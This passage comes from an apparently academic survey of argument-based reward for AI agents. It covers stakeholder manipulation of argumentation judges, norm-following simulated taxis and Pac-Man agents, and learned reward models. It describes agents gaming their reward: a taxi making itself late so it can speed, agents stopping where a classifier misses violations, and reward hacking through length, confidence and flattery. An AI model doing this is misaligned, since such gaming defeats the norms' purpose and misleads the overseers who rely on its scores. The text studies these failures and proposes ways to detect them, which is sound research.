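Here the hidden argument $d$ attacks $c$ and also attacks $a$ directly, because $a$ relies on a temperature reading from the same faulty sensor. The conflict can also be indirect. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé describe an example in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, where $w_1$ attacks $w_2$, $w_2$ attacks $w_3$, and $w_3$ attacks $w_4$. One person holds $w_1$ and $w_4$, which do not attack each other, and wants $w_4$ to win. Revealing $w_1$ defeats $w_2$, which leaves $w_3$ free to defeat $w_4$. If the person hides $w_1$, then $w_2$ defeats $w_3$ and $w_4$ stands.

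An argument *indirectly attacks* another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. Rahwan and colleagues prove that people who each want one particular argument to win do best by revealing all their arguments if none of them attacks the one they want to win, directly or indirectly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the person in the example also held an argument $w_5$ that attacked $w_3$, revealing $w_5$ would secure $w_4$, and hiding $w_1$ would gain nothing. In an earlier paper, Rahwan and Larson prove that for people who want as many of their own arguments as possible to win, honesty is always optimal exactly when no person holds an argument that attacks another of their own, directly or indirectly.

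These guarantees fail where a designer would most want them, because the building manager has a reason to lie exactly when holding evidence against their own case. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same question for judges that use preferred extensions in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

Preventing people from inventing arguments also requires that no argument a person lacks defends the one they want to win, either directly or through a longer chain with an even number of attacks. This condition is hard to meet if people can add any argument they like. For example, the manager could defeat $b$ by claiming that someone had booked the room by phone. The 2008 paper therefore assumes that an outside verifier checks whether a person could make each argument and excludes anyone who invents one.

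A provenance log, which links each argument to its author and evidence, would help with such checks. If the log includes the claim about a phone booking, an auditor can ask for the call record. Hiding an argument leaves no entry to check, and Rahwan and Larson call it "almost impossible to detect in practice". The best defence is to also ask people with different interests, such as the contractor who maintains the sensor, because the judge pools arguments and hiding $d$ works only if nobody else submits it. If $d$ comes to light later, the designer can use the log to recompute every reward it would have changed, although the agent will already have learned from the original rewards.

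### Arguing in turns

When the two sides argue in turns, they can also choose what to reveal in response to each other. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri) defines its subject as a competitive game in which two players take turns contributing arguments, each trying to settle an issue their own way. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) proves that deciding what to play at each turn is NP-complete in one formal version of such a game.

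This difficulty might also obstruct corruption, such as when the two sides secretly cooperate (collusion) or one obtains the other's arguments in advance (espionage). Maher showed in 2016 that both are computationally hard to exploit in games judged by the grounded extension. Under stable extensions, which must attack every argument they leave out, resistance to collusion depends on what the players want. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) identified corrupt behaviours that the earlier model did not detect and strengthened the model to catch them. An audit may therefore find nothing only because its designers did not anticipate the corrupt behaviour.

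As with voting, computational hardness offers little protection against manipulation in small cases. Someone with ten arguments can choose among 1,024 sets of arguments to reveal. Even at 6 milliseconds each, the time Alcaraz measured for a graph of 2,000 arguments, a program could test them all against a known opponent in about six seconds.

### Voting on the verdict

A group might receive a finished graph and vote on which arguments to accept, instead of submitting arguments. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy-Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2017) studies three ways to combine such votes. Each person labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Under the sceptical rule, the group accepts or rejects an argument only if everyone does, and then changes any label that the remaining labels cannot support to undecided.

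Suppose nobody has ranked the values in the care home, 99 people accept the argument for the camera, and one accepts the argument against it. Both arguments become undecided, and AJAR returns its default reward of 1/2. The result depends only on which opinions are present, not on how many people hold them, so one person can block any verdict.

Awad and colleagues find that all three rules generally give people reasons to lie, but that under the sceptical rule any strategic lie also benefits the other voters. This result assumes that everyone wants a group verdict close to their own, so it does not cover a person who wants a stalemate because the default reward suits them. The log would record the vote that caused the stalemate but not the motive for it.

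People may also vote on which attacks belong in the graph. *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, by Chen and Endriss, gives an example in which a majority vote merges three people's graphs into a cycle where $A$ attacks $B$, $B$ attacks $C$, and $C$ attacks $A$. None of these arguments can then be accepted. If the vote on one of the attacks is close, a single person can complete such a cycle and leave the judge with no verdict. Chen and Endriss prove that only a dictatorship can reliably preserve the most demanding properties that everyone's graphs share.

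### Stating the same argument three times

A person who can neither change the ranking nor hide anything may still be able to repeat an argument. For the life-first audience, AJAR's ratio for Hal was 2/3, with $A$ and $D$ as pros and $B$ as the only con. Suppose an opponent replaces $B$ with three arguments: the insulin belongs to Carla, Hal has no claim to it, and taking it infringes her rights. All three concern property and have the same attackers and targets as $B$. The life-first audience accepts them all, and the reward falls to

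$$\frac{2}{2+3}=\frac{2}{5}$$

Hal may still take the insulin, since $A$ withstands all three objections. But the reward for taking it is now less than 1/2, the reward when no pro or con stands. Hal's supporters could respond by splitting $A$ into three too, raising the reward to 4/7, and the two sides could keep splitting arguments indefinitely.

Repetition works because the ratio counts arguments. Repetition has no effect on π-NoCCHIO, whose judge checks only whether a norm is in the extension, because an exact copy is accepted exactly when the original is. Another of AJAR's rules subtracts the share of cons accepted from the share of pros accepted. It gives −0.33 both before and after the split, because all the cons are accepted in both cases. But if the graph also contained a con that the audience rejected, splitting $B$ would raise the share of accepted cons from 1/2 to 3/4. Methods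 that let several weak arguments jointly defeat a strong one can also be manipulated by repetition.

One remedy is to merge duplicates. Software can easily flag arguments that have the same value, attackers and targets, but a person has to review them because two independent objections may share all three. An opponent could also disguise a copy by giving it a different value or an extra attack. Another remedy is to count at most one pro and one con for each value. In Hal's case, this would make the split ineffective, but it would also merge $A$ and $D$, which both concern life, and change the honest reward from 2/3 to 1/2.

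An audit log helps more here than against hiding or false rankings, because it records all three versions of $B$ and their author. Anyone can then remove two of them and recompute the reward.

### Secrecy and the off switch

Alcaraz warns that stakeholders may withhold information if they expect others to read it, which is a drawback of keeping everything on record. In π-NoCCHIO's taxi example, a company that did not want competitors to learn when its taxis work might leave out the argument that a taxi is off duty. The exception that lets taxis stop on the road would then also cover off-duty taxis, and if no police argument applied, the judge would return 0 for a stop that should have earned −1.

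The log does not show whether the company made the omission to protect its schedule or to let its taxis stop more freely. An independent auditor could keep the full models confidential, which would reduce the company's fear of competitors. But then only the auditor could inspect the reasons for a reward, and a resident who objected to taxis blocking the street would have to trust the auditor's account.

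π-NoCCHIO's manual override raises a different problem. An intruder who reached the switches for the norms would not need to alter a single argument or ranking. The agent's behaviour would change immediately, and an auditor who checked only the graph would find nothing wrong.

A log of the switch settings would reveal the change, unless the intruder could also edit the log. Alcaraz's remedy is to give the most sensitive norms no switch. This prevents the attack on those norms, but the developer has to retrain the agent if someone successfully challenges one of them.

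## Simulated agents trained on argument-based reward

An agent may learn something nobody intended even when everyone who supplies arguments and rankings is honest. Researchers can only find this out by training agents, which they have so far done in simulations. These simulations show that agents can learn from the verdicts of an argument graph. In one, the agent also learned to wait until an exception freed it from a speed limit.

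### Two early trials

In 2014, Gao and Toni trained their simulated footballers with and without bonuses for following the accepted advice, and those that received bonuses learned faster. The bonuses cancel out over time and so don't change the agents' goal, which means these trials provide no evidence about agents whose goal comes from arguments.

The 2023 AJAR trial did make the judges' scores part of the goal. In it, several agents learned at the same time to distribute energy in a simulated smart grid. Neither trial included a reward model trained on human preferences, so neither can show whether arguments are a better source of reward than human preferences.

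### The taxi worlds

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO, whose judge reports only violations, on a simulated taxi. The basic world, Taxi-A, is a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and wall tiles. At every step, the taxi chooses one of four directions and one of two speeds. It has 60 steps to pick up a passenger and reach a building.

| Event | Task reward |
|---|---|
| Delivering a passenger | +100 |
| Each slow step | −1 |
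| Each fast step | −0.5 |
| Driving into a wall | −10 |
| Picking up the passenger at the parking spot | −5 |

One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot. The 5-point penalty represents the time a customer would need to walk to the parking spot.

Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, driving fast and stopping on the road. The taxi company and the police supply the arguments. Nothing attacks the norm against driving on the pavement. The company's argument that the taxi is late attacks the norm against driving fast, and a police argument that cities allow no exceptions attacks the company's argument. The norm against stopping uses the graph with the exception for taxis. That exception fails if the taxi is off duty or there is parking nearby. The company's model treats the taxi as off duty in the morning and at night, and as late whenever it carries a passenger in the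 evening.

Alcaraz compared a strict agent, which always puts avoiding violations first, with a tolerant agent, which accepts slightly more expected violations. Each trained for 2 million steps, taking a random action at least 10% of the time. Alcaraz then observed a separate run in which the agent followed its learned policy.

| World | Change from Taxi-A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | none | 77 points out of a possible 79, no violations |
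| Taxi-B | Steps without a passenger cost nothing, and a pick-up earns 50 points, or 45 at the parking spot | 140.5 points, the optimum, no violations |
| Taxi-C | With a probability of 10%, an override enforces the speed limit despite any exception | The agent obeyed the override |
| Taxi-D | A pavement tile offers a shortcut | The tolerant agent took the shortcut and earned more, at the cost of one violation |

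The taxi in Taxi-A falls two points short because it observes the time only in blocks of five steps. It cannot tell when morning is about to end, so it takes a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

In Taxi-B, the average reward and the number of violations both fell early in training. The taxi first discovered the bonus for picking up the passenger on the road, then learned that this pick-up was a violation. It gave up the bonus before it found the passenger at the parking spot, so the violation signal was clearly leading it to act against the task reward. In Taxi-D, Alcaraz set the tolerance to one violation, and the agent committed one.

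Both agents are variants of the same architecture. Alcaraz did not train a taxi on ordinary penalties or on a learned reward model, so the trial shows that the method is feasible but not that it has any advantage over these alternatives. The taxi also stored its Q-values in a table, which leaves open whether the method would work with the neural networks that larger problems require.

### Explicit norms in a larger world

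Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under explicit norms in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. Their trial did not use argument graphs, but it gives some idea of what to expect at a larger scale. Each norm is a logical formula that describes when a violation occurs, and the agent loses a fixed number of points for every violation. The maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. A power pellet lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each.

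Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 networks for each set of norms and tested each network on 10,000 games. The table shows the results for deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network.

| Norms | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ghosts eaten, for comparison) | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts except the blue one | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |

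The agents obeyed their norms almost perfectly. Their scores were lower mainly because of the ghosts they did not eat, since 3.71 ghosts are worth 742 points. For comparison, Neufeld and colleagues tested two rival methods, which averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game under the norm against eating any ghost. The taxi trial had no such comparison.

To set the penalty for breaking the norm against eating any ghost, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 values between 50 and 5,000 and settled on 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) had instead treated each norm as a separate objective, which made it possible to calculate penalties that enforce a given order of priority. According to Neufeld and colleagues, that calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small world.

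π-NoCCHIO needs no such search, because violations always come before the task. But Neufeld and colleagues object to strict priority in worlds that involve chance. A self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions will never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. In their own tests with two conflicting norms, moving closer to strict priority made the agent obey the higher norm slightly more often and the lower one much less often. The taxi worlds contain little chance apart from the random overrides, so they hardly test this objection.

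*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, 2024) penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance, because an agent that earns points for complying may prolong its run to collect more. This suggests a problem with AJAR's ratio, which gives 1/2 at every step in which no pro or con is accepted. If the designer adds the judge's score to the task reward, an agent that can delay the end of an episode by ten steps earns up to 5 points by doing so. π-NoCCHIO's judge never returns more than 0, so it gives the agent no such incentive.

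### Waiting for the evening

The taxi got its perfect score in Taxi-B by waiting until evening to pick up the passenger. Once it had a passenger on board, it counted as late, so the speed limit no longer applied and it could drive fast without committing a violation.

The agent earns 45 points for the pick-up at the parking spot and 100 for the delivery. The optimum of 140.5 is 4.5 points less than their sum, which matches the penalty for nine fast steps. Nine slow steps would have deducted 9 points, so the figures suggest that the trick gained the agent 4.5 points, or about 3% of the total.

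In Taxi-A, waiting would have lost the agent more points than it saved, because the agent also lost points for every step without a passenger. Taxi-B has the same norms, arguments and attacks, so an auditor who compared the two argument graphs would have found no difference. The exception became worth exploiting only because Alcaraz changed the task reward.

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this behaviour *norm avoidance*, where an agent follows the formal rules but exploits loopholes to circumvent their purpose. Logicians who study norms have discussed the problem since the 1990s. As an everyday example, Alcaraz cites the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, attributing it partly to people who wanted an excuse to go outside. Someone who already had a dog could take the same walk without circumventing anything.

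Alcaraz also describes a version of Pac-Man in which a norm forbids eating ghosts, except that Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man gains by seeking out orange ghosts so that this exception lets it eat them.

The later Pac-Man trial indicates how heavily agents may use a rewarding exception. When the norms allowed agents to eat the blue ghost, the deep Q-networks ate it 1.90 times per game, slightly more than the 1.85 times without any norms. Agents trained with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, ate it only 0.73 times, compared with 1.82 without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think these agents had more difficulty telling the ghosts apart. Eating the blue ghost was not norm avoidance, because the permission had no conditions. But agents trained with the two algorithms used the exception at very different rates,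 which nobody could have predicted from the norms alone.

### When the agent is responsible

To detect norm avoidance, a program has to distinguish an agent that complies with a norm from one that breaks it under an exception. Alcaraz uses two signals for this. $C$ is 0 if the agent complies and −1 if it does not. $D$ is −1 if an exception defeats the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal follows from them:

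$$V=\min(0,\;C-D)$$

| Taxi's behaviour | $C$ | $D$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives slowly, no exception applies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives fast, no exception applies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Drives slowly, although an exception applies | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Drives fast under an exception | −1 | −1 | 0 |

π-NoCCHIO's agent receives only $V$, so its training signal does not distinguish a taxi that keeps to the limit from one that has found a way around it.

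In Alcaraz's definition, a step is norm avoidant if an exception defeats the norm, the agent does not comply, and the agent has no excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- An external cause defeated the norm, and no path to the agent's goal complies with it.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

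As worded, a step is wrong under the definition if either excuse is missing. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would therefore be wrong, since it did not defeat the norm on the way to a goal. Alcaraz counts this behaviour as correct, so one excuse must be enough. The taxi in Taxi-B has neither excuse, because it made itself late, had no other goal that required the delay, and could have driven the same route slowly.

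To decide whether the agent or an external cause defeated the norm, Alcaraz gives the agent another set of learned values, $Q_D$. For each action, $Q_D$ estimates whether an exception will defeat the norm even if the agent afterwards does its best to keep the norm in force. The agent is responsible for the defeat of norm $n$ if it takes an action $a$ in state $s$ although some other available action $x$ has a higher value:

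$$\exists x\in A(s):\quad Q_D(s,x,n)>Q_D(s,a,n)$$

Alcaraz gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. Leaving on time has a $Q_D$ of 0 and waiting has −1, so the tram is responsible for its lateness. If a broken signal holds it up whatever it does, every action has a $Q_D$ of −1 and the tram is not responsible. The program stores the result because the speeding comes after the decision that made it possible.

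$Q_D$ cannot use the ordinary Q-learning rule, which adds up the signals over time. A defeated norm sends −1 at every step, so a tram that took five steps to reach the next stop would score −5, and one that took three would score −3. The slower tram would appear responsible merely because its journey was longer. Alcaraz's rule therefore keeps the lowest signal instead of the sum:

$$Q_D(s,a,n)\leftarrow Q_D(s,a,n)+\alpha\Big(\min\big(D,\;\max_{a'}Q_D(s',a',n)\big)-Q_D(s,a,n)\Big)$$

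Both trams then score −1.

The test is harsh when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a tram has a 10% chance of being late if it leaves now and an 11% chance if it waits a few seconds for someone running to catch it. Waiting lowers $Q_D$ from about −0.10 to −0.11. If the tram waits and a signal failure then makes it late, the test counts the tram as responsible, although waiting barely changed the risk.

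### Three remedies

Alcaraz proposes three ways to discourage norm avoidance, each of which adds further priorities to the agent's lexicographic selection.

| Remedy | Order of priorities | Knowledge it needs beyond the violation signal |
|---|---|---|
| Lex | violations, blameworthy non-compliance, task reward | whether the agent complied and whether an exception applied |
| Lex-C | violations, blameworthy non-compliance, goals reached, all non-compliance, task reward | the same, plus which steps reach a goal |
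| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but with some blameworthy non-compliance forgiven | the same as Lex-C, plus a record of whether the agent was pursuing another legitimate goal |

*Blameworthy non-compliance* means breaking a norm when the agent is responsible for the norm's defeat. The agent has to learn $Q_D$ and the values for ordinary non-compliance before it can learn the values for blameworthy non-compliance.

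Lex stops the tram's trick, because speeding after a deliberate delay now counts against the tram before the program takes the extra passengers into account. But Lex has no effect when an external cause creates the exception. For example, a car whose road is blocked will drive on the pavement if that earns more reward, even when there is a longer legal route.

Lex-C sends the car along the legal route. It ranks reaching goals above avoiding all non-compliance, so the car looks for ways to reach its destination and then picks the most compliant one. If the order were reversed, a car with no other route would stay behind the obstacle forever.

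Lex-O adds forgiveness for an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing another worthwhile goal. That goal must be reachable with as few violations as possible and without blameworthy non-compliance. An agent that takes such a path may then use the resulting exception.

Lex-C and Lex-O require someone to list the agent's goals and identify the steps that reach them. A goal that the agent can achieve three times needs three separate labels. This work is easy for a taxi with one destination, but much harder for an assistant with open-ended tasks.

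### Six test cases

Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small decision problems without chance, each with one norm. The baseline maximises task reward and ignores the norm.

| Case | Behaviour Alcaraz considers correct | Baseline | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks the only road | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
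| 3. An agent may buy outside energy only if it used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Use the optimal amount and buy none | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. As in case 3, but the agent can share the energy it leaves with its neighbours | Share the energy, then buy more | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. A tram can wait for passengers and then speed | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. As in case 5, but serving a busy stop is a second goal | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

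The baseline passes one of the six cases, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. When two paths scored equally under a remedy, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, so no pass depends on a tie being broken favourably.

The difference between Lex-C and Lex-O depends on a moral judgment about case 4. In that case, the agent uses less energy than it needs and then buys more, as in the trick in case 3, but its neighbours benefit. Alcaraz considers this legitimate and advises anyone who disagrees to use Lex-C, which would then pass every case.

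The baseline is also weak. In cases 3, 4 and 6 it violates the norm, which π-NoCCHIO's ordinary agent already learns not to do. That agent would have been a better comparison because it prioritizes avoiding violations but ignores how exceptions come about. It would presumably use too little energy in case 3 and hold the tram in case 5.

Alcaraz derived the six cases from the definition of norm avoidance by varying who defeated the norm, whether a compliant path exists and whether there is a second goal. A perfect score therefore shows only that Lex-O applies the definition correctly in simple worlds, not that the definition is right. The evaluation also left out Taxi-B, where the problem first appeared.

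The remedies may also block exceptions that people want an agent to use. Suppose a taxi is beside a car park and a customer is waiting in a street without parking. The norm against stopping on the road applies beside the car park, but the exception for taxis defeats it in the customer's street. The taxi could have stayed where the norm applied, so under the test it becomes responsible for the defeat as soon as it drives to the customer. All three remedies would then rule out the pick-up, although the exception exists to allow such pick-ups.

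This happens because people can understand an exception in two ways. Sometimes the original duty still matters, and the exception only excuses breaking it. Driving on the pavement is an example, so the car should take a longer route if it can. In other cases the exception removes the duty, so a taxi that stops for a customer breaks no duty. The remedies treat every exception as an excuse. Alcaraz doubts that a program can tell the two kinds apart without more expert knowledge.

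Agents can also learn norms from examples. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, by Scheutz and Little, uses expert demonstrations for this. Alcaraz expects such agents not to avoid norms if the demonstrators do not. But an agent may mistake the demonstrators' habits for norms. If everyone takes the lift to the tenth floor, it may conclude that using the stairs is forbidden.

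### What inspection adds

An auditor could tell from the judge's log which exception Taxi-B used to drive fast. While the taxi waits, the set of accepted arguments contains the norm against driving fast, and the taxi complies. After the pick-up, the set contains "late" instead, and the taxi drives fast. The judge returns 0 throughout, so the auditor could not identify the exception from the reward alone.

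Someone still has to check the steps, but 2 million are too many to read. A program could pick out those where $C$ and $D$ are both −1 and count them for each exception. If traffic caused the lateness, the taxi should be late about equally often throughout training. A steady rise in lateness as the taxi improves would suggest that it had learned to make itself late.

Even then, the graph does not show whether using the exception was legitimate. "Late" is in the accepted set whether the taxi wasted time or a customer called in the evening. Any time-wasting happened earlier, while the taxi was complying with every norm, so an auditor has to examine the sequence of steps as well as the verdict on each one.

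The graph does offer a clear way to object. The police could add an argument that the taxi delayed the pick-up on purpose and let it attack "late". The accepted set would then contain the new argument and the norm against driving fast, and the judge would return −1 for each fast step. But the judge would need to know how long a passenger had been waiting, which the taxi's state does not record, so the developer would have to add that information and retrain the agent.

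*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) presents a system that gives fuller explanations, using a logic program instead of an argument graph. In its example, a passenger asks a taxi to go east to a hotel, but the taxi drives west. The system explains that there is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency, and that going east would serve the taxi's duty to the passenger but oppose safety, which ranks higher. This tells the passenger why the taxi rejected going east, which a list of accepted arguments may not do.

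Neufeld and van Berkel trained the taxi for 2 million steps and tested it over 100 episodes. With the system enforcing the norms, the taxi always headed for safety when it should have, whereas without the system it failed to do so about seven times per episode. But it delivered its passenger in only 55% of episodes, down from 98%, sometimes because it waited in a safe place until time ran out. An explanation of each step could be correct without showing that passengers often did not arrive. Neufeld and van Berkel leave for future work explanations of behaviour over time, such as breaking one norm now to avoid more violations later.

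### Gaming the facts

In the taxi worlds, the simulator supplies the facts without error. A real taxi might use a classifier, a program that labels camera images, to decide whether a car park is nearby, and everything the judge computes would then depend on those labels. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels lead to unjustified or missed punishments, which can slow learning and produce worse policies.

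An agent can also learn where a classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier overlooks a nearby car park in 2% of the places where a taxi might stop. If its errors are random, the expected violation value for stopping on the road is about −0.98, and the taxi learns not to stop. If all the errors occur at one corner, where a billboard hides the car park, the value there is 0. The strict agent then learns that it can always stop at that corner, and it may drive there to do so.

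The classifier is 98% accurate in both cases. A developer who tested it on ordinary traffic before training the taxi would get that figure, but it would be a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy in the places the trained taxi seeks out. The taxi could also cause classification errors, for example by stopping where a parked van blocks its camera. Trial and error would lead it to whatever positions went unpunished, even if it didn't understand the classifier.

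Alcaraz's trials could not reveal such behaviour because their facts were always right. The Pac-Man trial shows how easily image-based software can confuse relevant facts. When the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat only the blue ghost, deep Q-networks that learned from images committed 0.10 violations per game, about twice as many as those that received the ghosts' positions and other features directly. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the ghosts' colours, which become very pale when the ghosts are edible. Only the agent had to recognise the colours, since the punishments were based on correct labels. A judge that relied on the same images might have punished the agent for eating the blue ghost.

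The remedies for norm avoidance would catch some of these cases. If the classifier misses the car park, the judge concludes that the exception for taxis applies. Lex can then detect that the taxi drove to a place where the norm no longer held and count the stop against it. But if the classifier fails to detect that the taxi has stopped at all, the judge records compliance and none of the remedies is triggered.

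The argument graph would not reveal either error, because the accepted set is correct for the facts the judge received. To find the errors, a person has to check the original images. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 images would include about four mistakes, but 200 images from the trained taxi's unpunished stops could include far more, since the taxi has learned to stop where the classifier fails. The developer can use those images to correct the classifier, but the taxi may find new errors when it trains again, so someone has to repeat the check after every round of training.

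## Comparison with learned reward models

In the taxi worlds, a simulator supplies the facts and three norms cover the task. Most requests to language models are much harder to define precisely. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer sympathises and suggests ways to recover, while another explains the physiology of stage fright and tells the user to practise more. Most people would choose the first answer immediately, but nobody could list in advance every argument for or against a possible reply.

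A learned reward model doesn't need such a list. Once fitted to people's comparisons, it can score any answer, including answers unlike those the labellers saw. It may also pick up considerations that people apply but can't state. Lai and colleagues therefore regard RLHF as indispensable for subjective tasks. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark based on human judgments, the models they tested picked the preferred answer about 72% to 80% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested an argument graph on such a wide range of requests.

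### Superficial cues and reward hacking

The main weakness of learned reward models is *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without giving better answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form exploits writing style, especially length. Agents learn to pad their answers with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

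Attempts to remove a reward model's bias towards long answers can create a bias towards short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five reward models on school maths problems. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

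Fein and colleagues also found that all five models favoured confident answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. The models also favoured agreement with the user, preferring a wrong answer the user had suggested on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. The figure was 31% for the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark. Training an agent on such scores rewards it for sounding certain and for agreeing with people who are wrong.

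Learned reward models can also miss simple errors. In *RLAR* (2026), agents trained with three different reward models scored zero on a set of school maths problems because they had learned to put every answer in the format required by a different maths test, which the reward models did not detect.

Benchmark scores may not reveal such problems. Lai and colleagues took two reward models that scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and used them to train two copies of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with the higher-scoring reward model became much worse at general, scientific and coding tasks, while the other kept improving.

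### How far a learned score can be inspected

Both reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so Lai and colleagues could look for an explanation by checking whether the reasons behind correct choices matched reference reasons. In the stage-fright example, a reward model might choose the sympathetic answer for its bullet points. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match for 59% of correct choices by the reward model behind the failed run, compared with 40% for the other.

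Training a reward model only to make correct choices can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices whose reasons didn't match the reference reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also rewarded sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of mismatches fell to 29.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote the reference reasons and checked the matches, so the mismatch figures depend on its judgment.

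Even when a reward model generates a good reason for its choice, that reason may not be what produced the choice. The text has no fixed connection to the choice, unlike the accepted arguments in an argumentation graph.

Another approach is to split the score into parts. In attribute-based models, people rate answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the reward is a weighted sum of the predicted ratings. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that the ratings are expensive to collect and that each predicted rating is still opaque. Their own model breaks the network's internal activity into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. The reward is

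$$r(x,y)=\sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. One feature, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. If somebody objects to its influence, a developer can change its weight, which leaves the score of every answer without that feature unchanged. This is far more predictable than refitting the whole network. But a language model writes the descriptions of the features, and if a description is wrong, the developer may be correcting something else.

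Fein and colleagues remove a bias without retraining. To find the direction in the network's activity that represents hedging, they average the activity for hedged answers and subtract the average for the same answers without hedging. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the activity for a new answer, they replace $h$ with

$$h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the bias against uncertainty and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The method did not work for flattery, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

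He and colleagues use their explanations of scores for a similar purpose. When an explanation points to a superficial feature, they add that feature to the answer people rejected and retrain the reward model to keep preferring the other answer, which they leave unchanged. The retrained models were harder to exploit on tests of reward hacking. In each of these cases, an outsider who disputes a score still depends on the developer to find the cause and fix it.

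Current benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model picks the right answer, not whether a person can find out why it did or have a mistake corrected. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, the model has to find the one good answer among four. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer tests for long answers, images and individual users' preferences.

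Benchmarks for reward models are weak predictors of how well the models work in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with how well the same models performed when used to select answers or to train an agent. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

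### Rubrics and constitutions

The main rival to argument graphs as a readable source of reward is a list of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a *constitution*, a set of general principles for all requests, from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular request or field. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, uses general principles to guide a language model that critiques and compares answers. With a rubric, a language model that acts as a grader usually checks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum:

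$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the grader's score for criterion $c_k$, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A person can see which criteria an answer passed, dispute one of them and recompute the sum. Rubrics therefore offer much of what advocates of argument graphs promise, and they work for open-ended language tasks.

However, the weights can be misleading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives a weight of 3 to a warning about a dangerous drug interaction and a weight of 1 to each of five criteria about layout. An answer with perfect layout and no warning scores 5/8, while one that includes the warning but meets only one layout criterion scores 4/8.

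Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies graders that return a score between 0 and 1. If a grader gives 0.95 for a pass and 0.05 for a fail on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, then passing instead of failing adds 0.9 to the sum for the first and 0.2 for the second. The first criterion therefore has 4.5 times the influence at the same published weight.

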